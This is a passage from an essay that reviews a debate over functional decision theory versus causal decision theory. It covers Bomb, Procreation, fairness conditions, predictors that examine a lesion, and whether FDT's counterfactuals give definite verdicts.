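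Heighn illustrates this with a thought experiment called Identical Rooms. You wake up in a white room next to Omega, a powerful being who appears in many of these puzzles. An hour ago Omega flipped a fair coin to decide which of two identical rooms to put you in, and he gave you a pill that made you forget what happened. He now offers you a box. If the coin landed heads, it contains $10,000. If it landed tails, it contains a fine of $100. Taking the box has an expected value of

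½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

so you should take it. Heighn then asks whether you should take it if the coin landed tails. He thinks this is the wrong question, because you have no way of knowing how the coin landed. In his view, MacAskill makes the same mistake by asking what to do given that the bomb is real.

However, the example depends on its payoffs. Suppose the box contains $100 after heads and a fine of $10 million after tails, which is closer to the stakes in Bomb. Taking the box then has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10,000,000 = −$4,999,950. You should leave it, even though your knowledge of the coin hasn't changed. Similarly, if the woman in Bomb thinks there is an even chance that she is simulated, she should take Right. Even if she cares about the real woman's money, Left is better only if she thinks the chance that she is real is below 1 in 100,000.

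She could reasonably think she is simulated if she were already sure she would take Left. The predictor almost never shows a real bomb to people who would take Left, so such a woman who sees one is almost certainly simulated. A woman who would take Right sees the bomb both in the simulation and in reality, so she can't infer from seeing it that she is simulated. Uncertainty about being simulated therefore supports taking Left mainly for people who were going to take it anyway. Heighn also says that the woman is really both people, "at different times", and must decide for both. This repeats his earlier claim that she makes the decision twice, which a CDT agent doesn't accept.

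omnizoid's two replies about the simulated sleepers apply here as well. The first was that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. One commenter on MacAskill's critique suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must be conscious too, in which case nobody can stipulate this. Even if omnizoid is right, an accurate simulation of him would also output "I'm conscious, so I'm real" and take Right. The predictor would then plant the bomb, and he would pay $100. His reply therefore doesn't get him the free box, but he never claimed that it would. He only needs it to show that he can know the bomb is real.

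His other reply was about a selfish person who doesn't know whether she is simulated. In Bomb, she would reason that if she is simulated, her choice doesn't affect her, because the simulation ends when she chooses, and if she is real, Left burns her. So she should take Right. A commenter on MacAskill's critique objected that even this person would want to commit herself to Left before opening her eyes. She can answer that she made no such commitment.

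A commenter on Heighn's 2025 post proposed a version of Bomb in which the simulation argument doesn't apply, because the predictor deduces what you would do by studying your brain, without simulating you. If her prediction still depends on your decision procedure, FDT still recommends Left. But since there is no simulation, you have no reason to doubt that you are the one who will burn. Other commenters said that FDT had never needed the simulation argument. If so, Heighn can keep the theory, but he needs another answer to MacAskill's point about full knowledge.

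### Caring about copies and keeping commitments

The selfish simulated person is a good example for readers who thought the two sides differed in how much they value their copies. Wei Dai partly agreed, but pointed out that an FDT-type agent can care more about some of her copies than others, as long as these weights stay fixed when she learns which copy she is. Heighn replied that an agent's values come from her utility function, not her decision theory.

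The brain-studying predictor is also a problem for the reader's suggestion, because that version of Bomb has no copies. When the woman takes Left and burns, only she could have benefited from her policy, and only in circumstances that didn't occur. To explain her choice by her values, we would have to say that she cares about saving $100 in a situation she knows she isn't in. omnizoid could accept this description of FDT and find the theory just as crazy.

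*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) offers a different interpretation. Everyone in the debate agrees that it can be useful to commit yourself in advance, for example to refuse blackmail. The post suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps this commitment acts like an FDT agent but doesn't have to claim that each act is rational when she does it. She can think of herself as loyal to her past self. omnizoid could accept nearly all of this, since he already thinks it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally later.

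Academic philosophers have a related debate about resoluteness, which means sticking to a plan against your present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. One is that she may act on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads her to an option she doesn't prefer. Heighn's thesis belongs with these arguments because he thinks the act itself is rational.

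Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational" so easily. He thinks it is too early to say that we should force our future selves to be irrational, because a more elegant account may have us always do what is rational. The author replied that rationality might have two parts, one about decisions and one about commitments, but admitted to thinking that the commitment reading ultimately fails.

It also fits some cases better than others. A CDT agent has a reason to commit herself to refusing blackmail if the commitment will affect a future blackmailer's prediction, but not if the prediction has already been made. The post's author thinks this hardly matters for real people, since nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough. But the predictor in Bomb is long dead, so a CDT agent making her general commitment today would have no reason to include Bomb.

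## Where they part: which tests are fair, and when a prediction depends on the choice

Heighn argued that FDT gives good advice in the blackmail case and in Bomb. He argued that Procreation, the other case omnizoid took from Schwarz, isn't a fair test of the theory. He and omnizoid also disagreed about whether a prediction depends on what the person decides when the predictor looks only at a lesion.

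### Procreation

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes someone wondering whether to have children. She knows that children would make her life miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. She highly values existing, even miserably.

If she follows FDT, she treats her father's choice as an output of her own decision procedure. If that procedure had advised against having children, he probably wouldn't have had her, so she has children and is miserable. If she follows CDT, she takes her existence as given, stays childless and lives happily.

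FDT's answer depends on the numbers. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to her, a miserable life 60 and never existing 0, and let r be the probability that her father faced the same choice. If he didn't, she exists anyway. A decision procedure that chooses to have children has an expected value of 60, and one that chooses to stay childless has an expected value of (1 − r) × 100. FDT therefore recommends having children only if r is above 40%.

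Some of Schwarz's readers thought the story was impossible. They argued that the woman's father also needed a reason to have children, as did his father before him. The first FDT agent in the family had no FDT father to worry about, so he would have stayed childless and the family would have ended with him. Schwarz answered that the woman only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. This is enough for the story to be possible, because the first ancestor could have had the same belief about his own father and been wrong.

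Heighn objected that the case punishes people for following FDT, whatever they decide. To show how easy it is to write such a case, he wrote a version in which the father follows CDT. He also wrote a version he considered fair, in which the father follows whichever theory his child follows. The table assumes that the father faced the same choice and, where he follows FDT, had the same belief about his own father.

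| Father's theory | Child who follows FDT | Child who follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| FDT (Schwarz's case) | Miserable life | Happy life |
| CDT, according to Heighn | Happy life | Never exists |
| CDT, corrected | Never exists | Never exists |
| Same as the child's | Miserable life | Never exists |

Heighn's verdict on the version with a CDT father is wrong. That father takes his own existence as given, so he has no children, whichever theory they would have followed. The FDT child therefore never exists either. If he had a child anyway, she would stay childless and live happily under either theory. Heighn concludes that FDT wins by asking what the FDT child should do once she exists, but asking whether the CDT child exists at all.

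In the version where father and child share a theory, FDT wins if we count outcomes from before the father's choice. But a CDT child who exists by chance in that version is still happier than the FDT child.

omnizoid replied that FDT agents in Schwarz's case could do better, by following CDT and remaining child-free. "Following CDT wasn't an option", Heighn answered, because the question was whether to procreate. omnizoid agreed that this was the question, but repeated that people who take his advice end up happier. Heighn dropped the subject in his closing post because he thought omnizoid was only restating his point.

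Heighn is right about the options, but omnizoid doesn't need the one he named, because an FDT agent could have stayed childless. Under CDT's counterfactuals, she would have been happy without children, but under FDT's, she wouldn't have existed. Heighn's claim that she couldn't do better than procreate assumes that FDT's counterfactuals are correct, which omnizoid denies.

### Which problems are fair

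Yudkowsky and Soares informally define a fair problem as one whose outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. They say that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT across fair problems, as long as the agent's beliefs are accurate, and that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care why you take one box. They would agree that a predictor who scanned a man's brain and punished him for following CDT had treated him unfairly.

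We learn little about a theory from a test that rewards people simply for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which says to choose whichever act comes first alphabetically. A predictor could make followers of this theory rich and everyone else poor, but that wouldn't be a reason to adopt the theory.

Several of omnizoid's examples are unfair in this way. He imagines a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, and roving bands who beat up followers of FDT. Like his demon who tortures the rational, these examples are meant only to show that being rational can leave you worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that no theory does best in every setting. The remaining question is whether Newcomb's problem is unfair too. A commenter replied that it isn't, because the payoff depends only on which boxes you choose, not on the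 theory that led you to choose them.

In 2026, omnizoid tried to remove this difference. He imagined a predictor who works out what you would do in Newcomb's problem and then offers you a separate box, containing a million dollars if you would two-box and nothing if you would one-box. He said Newcomb's problem is unfair in precisely the same way, since it also ties the money in a box to your judgment in a decision problem.

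Yudkowsky and Soares had mentioned almost the same predictor in 2017 and classed her as unfair because she rewards behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* gives a fuller version, called Newcomb's Revenge, and argues that this classification is arbitrary. A demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box if you would two-box in the original problem. You may take that box alone or also take a transparent one containing $1,000. Everyone takes both, so those who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000 and those who would two-box get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no more reason to expect the original demon than this one.

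Suppose you will meet either the original predictor, with probability n, or the vengeful demon, with probability v, and neither makes mistakes. One-boxing in the original problem is the better policy if

n × $1,000,000 + v × $1,000 > n × $1,000 + v × $1,001,000

which holds when n is more than about 1.001 times v. An FDT agent who knew these probabilities would include the demon in her calculation, because he reads the same output of her procedure as the original predictor. If vengeful demons were more common, she would two-box. So FDT doesn't commit anyone to losing money across the two problems, although an FDT agent who had good reason to expect only the original predictor will still do badly if she meets the demon.

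One of Schwarz's readers argued that the original kind of problem is far more common in ordinary life, since people often offer us trust or power based on how they judge our character. Schwarz replied, much as he had about blackmail, that the reader may be assuming people want only money or pleasure, when they also care about their integrity and reputation.

The fairness condition is also hard to apply. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this in a footnote about Fiona, their example of an FDT agent. Someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet Fiona always loses, while a CDT agent might not. They think the fair comparison would have the CDT agent face a copy of himself, but they don't know how to convert problems this way in general. Procreation has the same structure, with the father in place of the copy. Heighn's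 variants are attempts at the conversion.

An example from the comments on Schwarz's post shows the same difficulty without anyone's existence at stake. Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she paid in full only because she had read the FDT paper, worked out that FDT would tell him to return the $9, and found this amusing. Otherwise she would have paid him $10. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9 because ending up with $11 is better than being paid $10, whereas if he follows CDT, he keeps all $20. The reader who invented Alice considered her fair by any normal definition, since she never asked which theory Fred follows. A defender of FDT could call her unfair because her payment depends on FDT's output, which is Fred's own output only if he follows FDT.

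Schwarz objects more generally that the condition leaves "depends" undefined. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the opaque box as well as on what the agent does. If we say that the box's contents depend on her behaviour, we have already adopted FDT's view of dependence. MacAskill similarly thinks that doing best in an undefined class of problems is weak evidence for a theory.

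A commenter on omnizoid's last post in the debate suggested that he replace Procreation with Parfit's hitchhiker, once she has reached the city and can refuse to pay. Heighn couldn't call that unfair, since the driver cares only about whether she will pay. omnizoid agreed that the argument could be made that way, but thought the case less clean because the hitchhiker also acts earlier, in the desert, where she can try to be rational.

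He also had reason to avoid it because many people think she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may think so because refusing means betraying someone who saved her life. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where nobody has been kind to you and most people want both boxes, would have been a better replacement. Bomb is also fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the predictor responds only to which box you would take. omnizoid can therefore give up Procreation and keep his main objection.

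### The predictor who looks at a lesion

To decide whether a problem is fair in FDT's sense, we have to know which predictions depend on the agent's choice. MacAskill argues that FDT draws this line in an implausible place. He imagines a physical process S, like the lesion in the smoking case, that tends to make people one-box and also tends to put money in their opaque boxes. FDT treats this as a mere statistical regularity and recommends two-boxing. He then adds a person who looks at S and fills the box if S will make you one-box. He presumes that a defender of FDT will now want to one-box, since someone is making a prediction, and he asks why it should matter so much that the influence passes through a person.

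Heighn answered that only subjunctive dependence matters, and that there is none here because S doesn't compute your decision procedure and the person looks only at S. omnizoid insisted that there is subjunctive dependence, because the person fills the box only if your brain is likely to make you one-box. It seemed irrelevant to him whether she runs your algorithm or relies on something else that predicts its result, since the payoffs and the odds are the same.

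A commenter drew the causal structure to show why it matters to FDT. The lesion influences both your decision procedure and the person who fills the box. Your procedure doesn't influence her, so intervening on it leaves her prediction the same. omnizoid said it does influence her because she looks at your brain, but the commenter pointed out that this changes MacAskill's story. The commenter added that if the lesion did depend on your procedure, adding her still wouldn't change FDT's recommendation, which would be to one-box either way.

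In his closing post, written after he and omnizoid had chatted about the case, Heighn granted that if the person could infer your entire decision procedure from whether the lesion is present, an assumption he thought absurd, she could run the procedure and her prediction would depend on it. The problem would then be Newcomb's problem, and FDT would recommend one-boxing for the usual reason.

This is a good answer to the case with a person in the middle. omnizoid seems to have come to accept Heighn's reading of FDT by 2026, when he described a predictor who checks for a gene and said that FDT "isn't supposed to" recommend one-boxing there.

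In the closing post, Heighn quotes and answers only part of MacAskill's argument. MacAskill also imagines a long series of Newcomb problems in which S starts as a lesion and gradually becomes more complicated, until it is a predictor that reasons about what you will do. FDT recommends two-boxing at the start and one-boxing at the end, so a tiny physical change somewhere in between must reverse its advice. CDT has no such jump because it recommends two-boxing throughout, and standard EDT recommends one-boxing throughout if the statistics stay the same. Heighn replies that the jump happens where subjunctive dependence begins, but that doesn't explain how dependence could begin all at once.

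One way to soften the jump in FDT's advice is to let the agent be unsure which case she is in. Suppose she gives probability c to the prediction depending on her procedure, with 99% accuracy, and the remaining probability to its being a mere statistical regularity. One-boxing gains her an expected $979,000 in the first case and loses her $1,000 in the second, so she should one-box if c is above 1 in 980. At 1 in 980 the two acts are equally good, so a tiny change can reverse which one she should choose. But MacAskill can describe S in complete detail, leaving her unsure only about whether such a process counts as computing her procedure. To answer him, FDT's defenders need to treat dependence as a matter of degree and say how to measure it.

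MacAskill also questions how often FDT would recommend one-boxing. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or she might paint the transparent box your favourite colour, knowing you'll struggle to leave it behind. These methods could beat chance without representing your reasoning. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for liking FDT, because people who favour one-boxing don't seem to care how the predictor makes the prediction.

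The decision theorist who defended a pragmatic variant of FDT in 2026 accepts that the advice changes along the series, and thinks it changes more than once. In their view, you should two-box against a predictor who uses nationality, usually two-box against a shrewd human who goes by gut feeling, and one-box against a perfect simulator. If you become clever enough to detect whether you are in the simulation, you should one-box inside it and two-box outside. The advice depends on whether you can gain from a connection between your decision and the prediction. This makes the changes less mysterious, but we still need a way to recognise the connection.

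### Whether FDT gives any verdicts

In 2026 omnizoid made this his main objection, writing that FDT "is devoid of genuine content". A predictor who isn't running an exact copy of your mind uses a somewhat different algorithm. Suppose your algorithm in fact outputs one-boxing. To apply FDT, you need to know what the predictor's algorithm would output in the logically impossible world where yours outputs two-boxing, and omnizoid doesn't think there is any fact about that.

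Schwarz had explained the problem with such questions. Mathematicians suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work this way, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies that the opaque box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be necessarily true. An agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position, since she doesn't yet know her own output. They add that she needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor would respond. Their reply makes it plausible that an agent can do this reasoning, but it doesn't give a rule for doing it.

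One commenter on omnizoid's 2026 post answered that causal models have the same problem. Pearl explains causes in terms of interventions, and it is hard to say what an intervention is without mentioning causes. Another commenter questioned whether there is any fact about which possible world is closest to ours, as David Lewis's account of causation requires. Both are fair objections to the view that CDT's foundations are finished. But CDT doesn't need impossible worlds, and Pearl showed how to work out causal structure from experiments, while FDT still has no equivalent method for working out logical connections.

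Perhaps FDT could avoid impossible worlds by using ordinary probabilities. You would ask how rich you'd expect to be on learning that your algorithm one-boxes. omnizoid points out that this turns the theory into an updateless form of EDT, in which you evaluate policies without first taking observations into account. Learning that you are a one-boxer would suggest you have the lucky gene, so you would one-box even when the predictor checks only your genes. You would also give up smoking in the lesion case.

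He considers counting only correlations between algorithms, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. But an algorithm could check whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damage your health and make you more likely to smoke. Your output would then be correlated with that algorithm's, so under the revised theory you shouldn't smoke. FDT needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are connected that isn't just how often their outputs agree, and omnizoid doubts that there is one.

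It may not be clear when two algorithms are the same. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different functions if it means the same. MacAskill thinks nothing beyond the sign's meaning settles which is true, and that whether a predictor's simulation runs the same algorithm as you likewise depends on what its symbols mean. Accounts of computation that allow any mapping between physical states and symbols find too many matches. Some part of the US economy might happen to mirror your algorithm, and you would then have to imagine the economy changing with your choice.

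The best reply is that an FDT agent can work out the foreign calculator's output from ours without settling what the minus sign means. If f is our calculator and g the foreign one, then g(x) = −f(x) for every sum x, so if ours shows 76, the other shows −76. The defender of pragmatic FDT generalises this by counting two processes as equivalent if you can translate the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other. Nobody has found a usable translation between a person's brain and the US economy.

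This also suggests a way to tell a simulator from a gene without considering impossible worlds. You can vary the inputs, for example by changing the prizes until almost anyone would switch from one box to two. A simulator's prediction will change too, but your genes will stay the same.

Testing works less well for near-copies, such as the twin in omnizoid's prisoner's dilemma, who is similar to you but not exactly like you. Tests might show that you and the twin agree in 95% of cases, but not whether you would agree in this one, or whether the twin's choice would differ if yours did. The pragmatic agent weights her possible gain by the probability that the translation holds. This rule gives her a way to choose, but it isn't in the 2017 paper.

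FDT gives definite advice in Bomb, so omnizoid goes too far when he says that there is literally no situation in which it yields an answer. The predictor in Bomb simulates you, and if the simulation is faithful, no sensible translation makes its "Left" mean your "Right". Omnizoid himself calls FDT's advice there crazy, which assumes that it gives some. FDT's advice is not definite in his example of the imperfect twin.
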